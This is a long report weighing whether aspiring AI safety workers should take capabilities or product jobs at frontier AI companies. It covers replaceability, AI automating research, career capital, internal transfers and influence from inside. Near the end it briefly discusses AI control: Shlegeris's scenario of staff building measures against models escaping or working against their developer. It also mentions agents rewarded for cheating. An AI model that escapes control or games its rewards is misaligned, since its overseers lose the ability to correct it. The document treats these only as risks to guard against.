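An engineer's effect on the field also depends on whether someone elsewhere would soon have produced the same result. Even an engineer whom the company could not replace might discover a training method that a rival would have found three months later. The discovery would still give the company a lead, but the field as a whole would gain at most three extra months' use of the method.

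#### Why 80,000 Hours calls it a weak excuse

80,000 Hours did much to popularise replaceability but later tried to limit its use. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the argument, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It pointed out that the argument shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, so the harm they do can still be large.

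In its career review of frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an additional worker increases the amount of work done. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself even if someone else would do it.

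The shortage of talent is a good reason to doubt that research posts are easy to fill, but a weaker one for jobs that many ordinary software engineers or salespeople could do. The argument that replaceability is hard to model is less persuasive. Kuhn similarly argues that hiring is opaque, but Paul replies that this gives no reason to assume that one more applicant means one more worker. The simple supply-and-demand answer is still the best starting point. On that basis, someone who knows little about a particular job would assume that perhaps half of the harm would have happened anyway.

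An applicant can improve on that guess by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as the 2015 article suggests. It would also help to know how long the post has been open and whether the team would drop the project if the post stayed empty.

### When AI does much of the research

This section has so far counted only people as labour, but by 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported both figures from Anthropic's amended share filing.

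Claude was also taking over some of the research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% roughly six months earlier. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

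Growth in code output overstates how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) considered researchers who had spent half their time coding and whose code output then rose eightfold. A standard economic formula implies that they became about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. METR warned that even this may be too high, because AI writes wordier code and people now ask for code that is barely useful. The same formula implies that a 45-fold rise would make them 6.7 times as productive. But Anthropic said in August that AI had not doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

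A better test of whether AI can replace researchers is whether it can decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the expert. This measure of efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

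TasteVal gave the models their research problems, and people may still be better at choosing what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research from papers available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted broad directions well but specific approaches poorly. But the test rewards agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than theirs could score badly. People also disagree with each other about which research is better. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences between 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

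#### Human labour may matter less

If agents can do what researchers do, each new employee adds a smaller share of the research labour. If agents supplied half of that labour in the delay illustration, one more person would add 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and the seven hours would become three and a half. The Decoder describes a more extreme scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully takes over its own improvement and only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, another human researcher would add almost nothing.

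Agents also make people easier to replace, because a company that can't fill a post can give some of the work to AI. The labour-market formula leaves this out because it measures jobs rather than output. Good substitutes for human workers make employers more sensitive to wages, which raises *e*_D and the number of jobs each newcomer adds. But if agents would otherwise have done the newcomer's work, the extra job produces little extra research.

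#### The remaining people may direct more

On the other hand, agents may need people to tell them what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, up to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

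If each researcher directs a group of agents, adding one researcher to 1,000 still adds about 0.1% to the total. The company still gains seven hours, but it now makes more progress per hour. The gain would be larger if the company employed fewer researchers, or if the new researcher were unusually good at directing agents. Companies can also move scarce compute to the people who use it best, which would make individual contributions even more unequal.

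Both effects are probably happening, but to different people. The estimates above are probably too high for a junior engineer who mainly writes code or runs experiments that others designed, because agents increasingly do that work. They may be far too low for a researcher with excellent judgement about which problems to work on.

Agents can also make safety researchers more productive. Reuters reported that in the July week when safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, it took 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. Someone who moves into safety later could therefore achieve much more than a safety researcher could in 2022, if they move while agents still need people to direct safety work.

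## What the job is worth to a later safety career

People who take a fallback job expect it to make them better at safety work, or at least easier to hire. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people, a frontier AI company offers some of the best career capital for AI safety. But career capital has several parts, and a job can provide some without the others.

Three recent surveys show what safety employers want. MATS Research conducted 23 interviews in late 2025. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports conversations with hiring managers, and 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people who run organisations in the field. None of them reports whether applicants from frontier AI companies did better than others, so readers have to infer the fallback's value from the qualities employers say are in short supply.

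### What employers want and what the job supplies

Engineering skill probably transfers best. BlueDot's hiring managers want engineers who have made good design decisions on large codebases and shipped good code somewhere demanding, and who can turn a vague request into a working system. MATS Research adds that people need to find their way quickly around a large codebase and coordinate with other teams, which is hard to practise alone. An engineer who works on training runs does all of this. Some safety organisations badly need such people. Benjamin Todd said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that METR had about 30 projects it wanted to do but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

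But people can learn most of these skills elsewhere. BlueDot's own examples of demanding workplaces are big technology companies and fast-moving startups. The main exception is building safety measures into a company's models. For example, an engineer might have to make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research found that nobody can study this kind of work outside the frontier companies. So a frontier job has a special advantage mainly for people who later want to do safety engineering at a frontier company.

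Safety employers find research judgement harder to find. MATS Research describes it as the ability to spot promising directions, choose projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. An engineer who carries out other people's plans gets little practice at this, while a capabilities researcher who chooses experiments gets a lot. Expert 8 in the anonymous 80,000 Hours survey expects some of this expertise to become useful for safety, for example in how models behave in unfamiliar situations. But a capabilities team can often test an idea by checking whether the model scores higher. A safety researcher who suspects that a model is hiding something first has to work out what to measure, and a capabilities job may give little practice at that.

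Employees also learn about unreleased models and research plans. These details soon go out of date, and employees can't share the company's secrets with a new employer, but they can keep a general sense of how companies build large models and make decisions about them. People in some safety roles get part of this knowledge without building the models, though that doesn't help someone who can't get such a role. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that developers sometimes give METR nonpublic access, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks before their release.

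Contacts matter more than a famous employer's name because safety employers rely heavily on references from people they know. A capabilities engineer can earn one by doing a project with the company's safety team, but a salesperson in another office may never meet that team. BlueDot's employers also look for commitment to the mission, and ideally "career choices that reflect that conviction". An employer who applied this test strictly could count a capabilities job against an applicant.

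Many applicants lack knowledge of AI safety itself, and they don't need a new job to get it. Several of the leaders who responded to 80,000 Hours thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for talented people, or for people with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research. BlueDot has an interest in recommending its own course, but the course is free and takes 30 hours, so someone could do it alongside almost any job.

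Savings from these jobs make it easier to accept a safety organisation's lower pay later, or to spend a year on independent research. People can also donate their savings, although METR, for example, does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

### Training engineers, fundraisers and publicists

Expert 1 thought that technical staff at frontier companies pick up good skills, but that raising money or creating hype teaches little of use on projects devoted only to safety. The claim about fundraising is still plausible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from 2026, reports that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and that one funder, Coefficient Giving, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. Someone who has sold shares to investors would have to learn to persuade a small group of specialists who want to reduce risk and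 don't expect a profit.

Publicists may now have better prospects than Expert 1 suggested. Todd calls communications a huge bottleneck, and BlueDot's hiring managers want people with a record of producing good material for particular audiences. Publicists can show their past work to a new employer, which engineers on secret projects often can't do. But a portfolio of product launches doesn't show that a publicist can explain the dangers of AI accurately.

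Operations experience may transfer even better. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations looking for senior operations people mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the mission. According to the 80,000 Hours survey, chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to find. Someone who worries about AI risk and has helped a company grow quickly would therefore be unusual. But they could gain that experience at many other companies, and several of the leaders surveyed recommended startups. A training engineer gains more from working at a frontier company, because few other employers train models at that scale.

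### Costs that continue after the job

Frontier companies usually pay employees partly in shares, which can limit what those employees may do next. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on Apollo's evaluation of it. The rule doesn't cover past employment, so a former employee could satisfy it by selling the shares, if the company allows the sale.

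A past employer stays on your record, which can matter in government. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started work in April 2026 as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The White House pushed him out four days later. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The case shows that a company's political disputes can hurt its former employees, though it is weak evidence about how governments treat junior applicants.

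Holding both kinds of job at once is riskier. Matt Clifford gave up the chair of ARIA, a British government research funder, after joining Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Members of Parliament asked how anyone had cleared the conflict of interest.

Some companies have also restricted what people may say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and it stopped only after a public outcry. Such an agreement would seriously hamper policy or advocacy work. 80,000 Hours warns that a company could still pressure former employees in other ways.

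Experts 3 and 5 want people who advance capabilities to keep their results private. An engineer who follows this advice does less harm but has less to show the next employer. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly advised job seekers to publish their work, because employers want proof of what an applicant can do.

The job also takes time away from safety research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical safety fellowships in 2026 alone. Someone who returns after two years of capabilities work will compete with many of these people, who will have safety projects and references from safety researchers.

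### How other options compare

The table gives rough ratings for the main alternatives. They describe a typical job of each kind, and a good manager or supervisor could change several of them.

| Option | Engineering skill | Research judgement | Knowledge of unreleased systems | Safety contacts | Credential | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer at a frontier company | High | Medium | High, but secret | Medium | High | High |
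| Fundraiser or publicist at a frontier company | Low | Low | Some | Low | Medium | High |
| Software or machine learning job elsewhere | High | Low to medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Doctorate | Medium | High | Low | Depends on supervisor | High for research | Low |
| Independent research | Medium | Medium | None | Low without a mentor | Depends on results | Negative |
| Junior job at a nonprofit or government institute | Medium | Medium | High only at evaluators | High | Medium | Low |

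An ordinary software job is the closest substitute for a capabilities or product job at a frontier company, since it teaches much of the same engineering without directly advancing frontier AI. 80,000 Hours suggests large technology firms, or companies that build AI products in fields such as medicine without pushing the frontier. A computer security job would be especially useful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company posts on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills.

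A doctorate gives more practice at choosing research questions, but it takes years. The supervisor matters a great deal. Employers told MATS Research that academic references are usually too glowing to be informative, but that they take seriously an assessment from a safety researcher they know. Independent research is quicker to start and produces work the person can publish. It also tests whether someone can work without supervision, which employers say a three-month fellowship is often too short to show. But independent researchers get little feedback, and many run out of money.

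An ordinary government job may prepare people for policy work better than a product role at a frontier company. MATS Research found that the main gap among governance applicants was direct government experience combined with policy knowledge. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how they make rules, and they can't learn all of this from reading. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty.

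A junior job at a safety nonprofit or a government AI institute would usually be better than any of these jobs, but people considering a fallback have often already failed to get one. 80,000 Hours listed the American institute among the best alternatives to frontier companies, but it has since become a weaker option. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

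It is still worth applying for jobs that seem too senior. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that 80,000 Hours says people usually move into grantmaking after gaining expertise elsewhere, yet Julian Hazell's first full-time AI safety job after graduate school was as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Todd recommends that people who get no offer spend a year or two learning a useful skill, and suggests startups, government or work on a different cause. The blog Cold Takes had earlier advised people to build skills outside AI if the only AI jobs available were a mediocre fit.

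### How much time the skills have to pay off

Skills are worth more to someone who has longer to use them. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios:

1. The frontier companies are right, and they automate AI research within a couple of years. AI then helps to improve itself, and AGI arrives around 2030 or even in 2028.
2. The same thing happens more slowly. Shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay an automated AI researcher until the early 2030s.
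3. Current methods stop working or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stays slow for perhaps several decades.

Todd thinks the third scenario is becoming less likely. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, which fits the first best. In that scenario, someone who starts a two-year fallback job now may finish it after AI has taken over much of the research they were training to do. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who forecasts a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

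Learning can still be worthwhile. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd says that people should plan around the years when they could do the most good, which may continue well after AGI arrives. He suggests planning at least five to ten years ahead. He estimates that if a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, they make up for the time spent in four or five years.

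The exact answer is slightly longer. If someone spends *s* years of a *T*-year horizon on training, and the training multiplies their later output by *m*, it pays off when

(*T* − *s*) × *m* > *T*

If training takes one year and yields a 20% gain, it is worth it only if *T* is more than six years, including the training year. The threshold is lower if the person also does useful work during training.

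Someone without a safety offer doesn't give up a safety job to train, so they have to compare one way of training with another. Suppose that two years at a frontier company would make them 30% more productive at safety work, that two years at an ordinary software firm would make them 20% more productive, and that both jobs are certain to lead to safety work. The table gives the result in years of safety work at the person's current productivity.

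| Horizon | After the frontier job | After the software job | Advantage of the frontier job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 years | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 years | 10.4 | 9.6 | 0.8 |

If the person has three years, the frontier job adds only about five weeks' worth of safety work compared with the software job, before counting the harm from speeding up AI. Leaving late can easily erase the frontier job's advantage. If the person has six years but stays at the frontier company for three instead of two, they do only 3.9 years' worth of safety work, much less than after the software job.

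#### New graduates and senior officials

Todd thinks the right plan also depends on career stage. He advises younger people to give more weight to slower scenarios and keep building career capital. Others argue that everyone should act as if AGI will come very soon, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. In that scenario, though, a student who starts university in 2026 might not even graduate before AGI arrives. Todd estimates that someone who has spent ten years rising through government could help perhaps 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A senior official has less left to gain from training and can concentrate on the next few years.

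His example is a better argument for a long career in government than for a fallback job at a frontier company. A junior engineer is unlikely to become ten times as useful in two years. The example also assumes that the graduate can still work their way up, which is less certain if employers need fewer junior staff.

### Which skills AI will leave useful

The employers MATS Research interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and will rely more on people who can choose research directions, work well with others and manage AI agents. Many still want researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established research plan. These forecasts could be wrong, and MATS Research says it has not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject held up.

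If they are right, a job that mainly teaches someone to write code or run other people's experiments is poor preparation for a later safety career, even at a frontier company. Senior engineers already get more from AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when an agent has designed something badly. Juniors often accept the agent's code, and someone else has to rewrite it. Juniors may learn to spot these mistakes sooner at a frontier company, where they use the newest agents every day and good engineers review their work.

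Even judgement may not stay scarce for long, since the best model in TasteVal already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The details of an offer therefore matter more than the company's name. An applicant could ask who decides which experiments to run, how much of the code the team's agents write, and how soon a new hire gets to direct a project.

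## Moving from a capabilities or product team to a safety team

Many people who take a fallback job plan to transfer to a safety team at the same company. By then they will know the company's code and perhaps some of its safety researchers. But the safety team must have an opening and choose them for it, and their current manager usually has to approve the move.

### How a transfer works

The most detailed public account of the transfer process is *Google Internal Transfer (process, tips, prep)* (Peña, 2024), which covers Google, the owner of Google DeepMind. Peña wrote it with a career coach who had spent 12 years at Google, and it appears on the website of a firm that sells interview coaching. Staff generally need a year in their current job and their manager's approval before they apply for posts on an internal job board. Google gives its own staff some priority, but a stronger outside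 candidate can still beat them. These rules may have changed since 2024 or may differ at Google DeepMind.

The next steps depend on how different the new job is. An engineer who moves to the same kind of role on another team usually has only light interviews. Someone who changes occupation within the technical staff must show samples of relevant work and go before an internal committee, much as an outsider would, and may drop a level. One data scientist who became a product manager had three interviews and submitted several letters of support.

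Under these rules, a software engineer on a product team could join a safety team as a software engineer fairly easily. A salesperson would find it much harder to move into alignment research, because Google has stricter skill requirements for moves from business jobs into technical ones. For most people in sales or communications, the realistic target is a similar job that supports safety work.

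Anthropic seems to have had fewer fixed rules, at least until recently. Its January 2026 job advert, *Internal Mobility Program Manager*, was for someone to build a transfer programme "from the ground up", fix gaps in policy and track how well the programme worked. Staff may be able to move faster where there are few rules, but they have less to appeal to if a manager refuses.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to publish how many employees try to move to a safety team or how many succeed, so anyone relying on a transfer has to guess how likely it is.

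Someone accepted onto a safety team may still have to wait before leaving their current team. The public staff handbook of GitLab, a software company, gives an idea of ordinary practice in the industry. Its *Promotions and Transfers* page requires an open post and at least two interviews for both internal and external candidates. The old and new managers then agree on a transfer date. The *Internal Hiring Process* page suggests four to six weeks, or a month in which the person splits their time between the two teams.

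Managers have a reason to delay a good engineer's departure. Doing the job badly won't help the engineer move, because Peña expects the new team to ask the current manager about the engineer's performance. So people have to do capabilities work well to move to a safety team, and the better they do it, the more they speed up AI in the meantime.

### Competing with outside applicants

Safety teams already know some outside applicants well. In early 2025, about ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team were doing substantial mentoring outside the company. Over the previous year they had supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers, according to Google DeepMind. A team may know someone it has supervised for months better than it knows a pretraining engineer at its own company.

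Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave two examples when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in September 2025. Arthur Conmy, who runs the group that applies interpretability research to Google's products, had trained under Nanda at MATS. Josh Engels left a doctorate in interpretability a few years early to join Nanda's team.

Google DeepMind's safety team reads outside applicants' CVs and a short note from each, then holds a screening interview. A fairly small number of applicants get about four more interviews, and a very small number then meet particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether existing employees can skip any of it.

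The team wants people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity. Applicants whose previous jobs had no clear connection to extreme risks, which would include most capabilities engineers, need to explain why they want to change direction. But they don't need to have read hundreds of papers on alignment. In the 2025 hiring round, the team looked for people who understood the basic problem and could reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

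Good engineers have the best prospects. The same team had recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone's research, and in the interview Nanda invited fast, capable engineers to email him, "especially if you work at Google". He said they could be very useful even if they knew little about research or machine learning. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety team wants people from elsewhere in its own company, but it is only one invitation from one team, and it is more than a year old.

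At Anthropic, engineers who fine-tune models may find it easier to move to a safety team than other capabilities staff do. The Alignment Science team often works with the Fine-Tuning team, according to an Anthropic job advertisement, so a fine-tuning engineer could earn a reference from Alignment Science through ordinary work. Someone who works on chips or billing would have to set up a joint project themselves, probably in their spare time.

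Transferring from another team may not be quicker than re-applying from outside. Anthropic lets rejected applicants re-apply after 12 months, and sometimes sooner, according to its *Shape how AI meets the world*. Google staff generally wait about as long before they can apply for a transfer. Someone rejected by a safety team could spend the year on a mentored safety project, then re-apply with better evidence of their ability and without having helped to build stronger models.

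### People who moved, stayed or went elsewhere

Emmanuel Ameisen did make this move at Anthropic. He joined from the payments company Stripe, where he was a senior machine learning engineer, and trained Claude to be better at programming and using tools. He now works on Anthropic's interpretability team, according to O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen*, and has led work on tracing a model's internal reasoning steps. An Anthropic job advertisement for interpretability recommends a podcast with him as an introduction to the team. The work fits the definition of a safety role fairly well, since Anthropic says that its interpretability methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

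His first job is harder to classify. An earlier biography, TWIML AI's *Emmanuel Ameisen*, says he fine-tuned models to be "more helpful, harmless, and honest", which sounds much more like safety work than training a model to program does. The job may have included both. Neither biography suggests he took it because he couldn't get a safety role. He was an experienced engineer who had led an AI training programme, so his career is weak evidence of a recent graduate's chances.

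Nick Joseph worked on capabilities for years. He was one of the small group who left OpenAI with Anthropic's founders, and by May 2024 he was Anthropic's head of training, managing more than 40 people, according to 80,000 Hours. His case isn't evidence of a failed transfer unless he wanted to move to a safety team, because people can also decide that they do more good by staying in capabilities work.

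80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting during the hiring process that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for different ones. It doesn't name the companies or say how often this happens. A recruiter may simply think the candidate fits another team better. Still, the applicant should judge the new job separately, because the reasons for wanting the safety role may not apply to it. The two MATS alumni who went into pretraining at Anthropic show that people with safety training do take such jobs, but not whether anyone steered them there.

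Companies can also reorganise the team that someone hopes to join. Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in spring 2024. The team reportedly hadn't received computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In 2026 Google planned to move about 90 people who assessed AI's risks and social effects out of Google DeepMind, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some of them feared that the move would harm their work, which included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks.

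People who have moved to safety teams are much easier to find than people who planned to move but didn't. Safety researchers publish papers and appear on podcasts, and their biographies mention their earlier jobs. When an engineer's transfer request fails, neither the engineer nor the company has a reason to announce it. Someone who loses interest in moving may never think that their original plan failed. If five people have moved and written about it, we can't tell from their accounts whether ten people tried or 500.

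### The break-even chance of a transfer

Without a known transfer rate, it is still possible to calculate how high the chance would have to be. Four quantities matter:

- *h* is the harm the person does in each year of the fallback job.
- *t* is the number of years they spend in it before moving.
- *b* is how much more good they do in each year of safety work after a transfer than they would have done by the next-best route.
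- *T* is the number of years, counting from now, in which that safety work still matters.

The total harm is *h* × *t*. A transfer leaves *T* − *t* years of safety work, so it gains *b* × (*T* − *t*). If the chance of a transfer is *p*, the expected gain equals the harm when

*p* = (*h* × *t*) / (*b* × (*T* − *t*))

Suppose, for illustration, that the job lasts two years and that each year in it does a fifth as much harm as a year of the extra safety work does good (*h* = 0.2*b*). Nobody has measured either quantity. The fallback then breaks even at a 5% chance of transfer if the safety work matters for ten years from the start of the job, 20% if it matters for four years, and 40% if it matters for three.

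These figures assume that anyone who doesn't get a transfer leaves after two years and then does as much good as they would have done by the next-best route. Suppose instead that they stay in the job and keep doing the same harm every year until *T*. The break-even chance becomes

*p* = (*h* × *T*) / ((*b* + *h*) × (*T* − *t*))

| Years in which safety work matters (*T*) | Chance needed if the person leaves after two years without a transfer | Chance needed if the person stays |
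|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 21% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% |

Being willing to leave cuts the required chance to about a quarter with a ten-year horizon. It makes less difference with a three-year horizon, because only one year remains after the first two.

A slow transfer can also ruin the plan. If the safety work matters for four years and the move takes three years instead of two, the required chance for someone who would then leave rises from 20% to 60%. A year's wait for eligibility, a few months of interviews and a month or more to be released from the current team could account for much of such a delay.

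The result depends just as strongly on *h*. If a year of the job does as much harm as a year of the extra safety work does good, the chance of a transfer must be at least 25% for the fallback to break even over a ten-year horizon. Over four years the chance must be 100%, and over three the fallback can't break even. Someone who thinks that engineers who train models do serious harm will therefore reject a plan that looks good to someone who thinks they do little, even if both expect the same chance of a transfer.

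The most important thing the formula leaves out is probably the safety work the person could have done during the first two years. If the next-best route would have produced independent research worth 0.3*b a year, taking the fallback loses 0.5*b a year in total, and the required chances become 12.5%, 50% and 100%. The formula also leaves out co-option, donations, any good influence on the company, and a later move to a safety organisation elsewhere, which could help almost as much as an internal transfer. It also gives every year of safety work the same value, although the years just before AGI may matter most.

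An engineer who expects to work closely with a safety team might reasonably put their chance of moving to one above 20%. For a salesperson who hopes to become an alignment researcher, even 5% may be too high. These are guesses, but an applicant can improve on them by asking the company about such moves before accepting an offer.

### What to ask before accepting

An applicant can first ask whether the safety team would take them now. Expert 1 in the anonymous 80,000 Hours survey advises asking about this specifically, rather than assuming that the choice is between a pure capabilities role and nothing. If the team says no, it may explain what the applicant lacks and whether the job on offer would provide it.

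An applicant should then ask how many people from this team applied to move to safety in the last two years, how many succeeded, and how long it took them. If a recruiter only names one person who moved, the applicant still won't know how often transfers succeed. If the company doesn't keep these figures, the applicant can ask to speak to someone who moved and someone who tried and didn't. Nanda recommends talking candidly to people who already work for a prospective manager, because applicants know so much less than the people hiring them. Those employees may also know whether the manager has let people transfer before.

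Any promises about a transfer are worth requesting in writing. An agreement could give the earliest date on which the person may apply and commit the manager to releasing them within, say, six weeks of an offer. It could also say what happens if the manager leaves or the company reorganises the team. A company is unlikely to guarantee a safety post, since it can't know which posts will be open or who else will apply. But if a manager won't even agree to a release date, the move may be difficult.

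Part-time safety work is probably more valuable than a promise of a later transfer, because it starts immediately and produces the evidence a transfer requires. 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers and engineers may be able to spend some of their time with a safety-focused research group. Expert 1 expects people can tilt a capabilities role towards safety projects a reasonable fraction of the time. The data scientist in Peña's account arranged to spend half her time on product management before she moved. An applicant should ask which tasks the manager would remove to make room for safety work. Google once encouraged staff to spend 20% of their time on their own projects, but employees now joke that it is "120% time", because it comes on top of a full job.

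Finally, the applicant should choose a date to leave if no transfer has come, preferably before starting the job, because the calculation tends to favour one more year whenever someone repeats it. Suppose someone with a ten-year horizon has spent two years in the job. On the illustrative figures, a third year does harm worth 0.2*b*, while a transfer at the end of it would gain 7*b*, so even a 3% chance seems to justify staying. The same reasoning will apply a year later, when a 3.3% chance would be enough. Setting a date in advance, and giving it to a friend who doesn't work at the company, makes it harder to keep extending the job for a small chance of a transfer.

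## What an employee can change from inside

An engineer who never gets a transfer might still do some good by making the company more careful. The five main ways are to make careful decisions in their own job, persuade colleagues, join other staff in pressuring management, report wrongdoing, and resign publicly.

The table gives rough judgements of what each one takes and how much of it two typical employees have.

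| Route | What it takes | Junior capabilities engineer | Product worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in one's own job | Control over details that affect safety | Some | A little, mostly over product settings and claims to customers |
| Persuading colleagues | A reputation for good work, social skill and access to whoever decides | Little at first | Very little on research, more on products |
| Joint pressure | Many colleagues who want the same thing and are hard to replace | One signature | One signature, from someone easier to replace |
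| Reporting wrongdoing | Evidence of a specific breach, and legal protection | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Resigning in public | Savings, freedom to speak and public attention | Possible, but few people will notice | Possible, but even fewer will notice |

### Decisions in one's own job

An engineer who writes training tasks can make sure that an agent gets no reward for cheating. A product engineer can require confirmation before an agent deletes a customer's records, and a publicist can refuse to exaggerate what a model does. Employees can make these choices without anyone else's agreement as long as the burden on the company is small, but a manager can overrule any that would delay a release.

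Expert 11 in the anonymous survey by 80,000 Hours gives a much more dramatic example, in which an engineer might have an insight that would bring AGI six months closer and could decide not to tell the employer. Very few people will have such an insight, and keeping quiet would delay AGI by less if a colleague or a rival would soon have the same idea.

### Whether one voice can persuade a company

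Expert 4 supports taking a capabilities role to lobby for work on AI risk only if the role is very senior, and opposes it for junior staff. Expert 10 is more hopeful and calls employees part of an organisation's "conscience". Expert 10 suggests they spend at least 95% of their work time doing the job well and the rest questioning the company's actions. Criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, so people who are struggling should improve or leave before they debate strategy.

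In its career review, 80,000 Hours repeats much of Expert 10's advice but says that influence over a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It sees such influence as a bonus that is more likely at a smaller company, and expects that speaking up often won't make a difference. Speaking up can also backfire, because someone who argues badly may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

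Expert 4 and Expert 10 disagree less than they seem to, because Expert 4 is discussing a reason to take a job and Expert 10 is mostly describing how to behave in one. A junior engineer could follow both by joining for other reasons and speaking up occasionally, without counting on it to change anything.

Expert 8 is more optimistic about what ordinary staff can change. Expert 8 thinks much of the good that safety researchers do comes from influencing the norms of their workplaces, and that safety ideas only matter if people in other fields adopt them. Expert 3 thinks the harm of speeding up AI completely outweighs any such influence. Expert 3 adds that taking the job also does cultural harm, because it weakens the message that conscientious people would send by refusing.

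Convincing colleagues of the danger may not change what an AI company does. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that AI companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, a new engineer who warns colleagues at Anthropic about extinction will mostly be telling them what they already believe. There may be more people to persuade at OpenAI, where the former employee Jacob Coxon says many staff haven't absorbed what is at stake.

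Expert 11 thinks the most useful thing to change is how much the leading companies trust each other. An employee would make a worthwhile contribution by honestly bringing about a 1% reduction in one company's estimate of the chance that another would turn on it after building transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might be too small to justify a capabilities job, and 10% would be more than enough. It's hard to see how anyone would measure this. Senior researchers who know their counterparts at other companies might achieve such a reduction, but an engineer who builds billing software has almost no opportunity to.

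### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues for having concerned staff even at an incautious company. He imagines a developer that talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its models will work against it. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital, so they can keep working there only while it is easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

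The ten could gather evidence of danger to win over others, introduce measures to make it harder for a model to escape or cause other serious harm, and do research towards a model they could trust. Their measures would have to be cheap and cause other teams almost no trouble, or those teams would get the measures removed. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's compute. He thinks ten very thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk, especially if researchers outside the company developed methods that suit a small budget.

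Several commenters think this is too optimistic. One, who has worked at Google, says that almost anything useful affects other people's work, since even asking them for information takes up their time. This commenter also thinks the group would get less compute. Ten people among 1,000 researchers might start with 1% of the company's compute, but the company would value their work less than other research, so they might end up with 0.3%.

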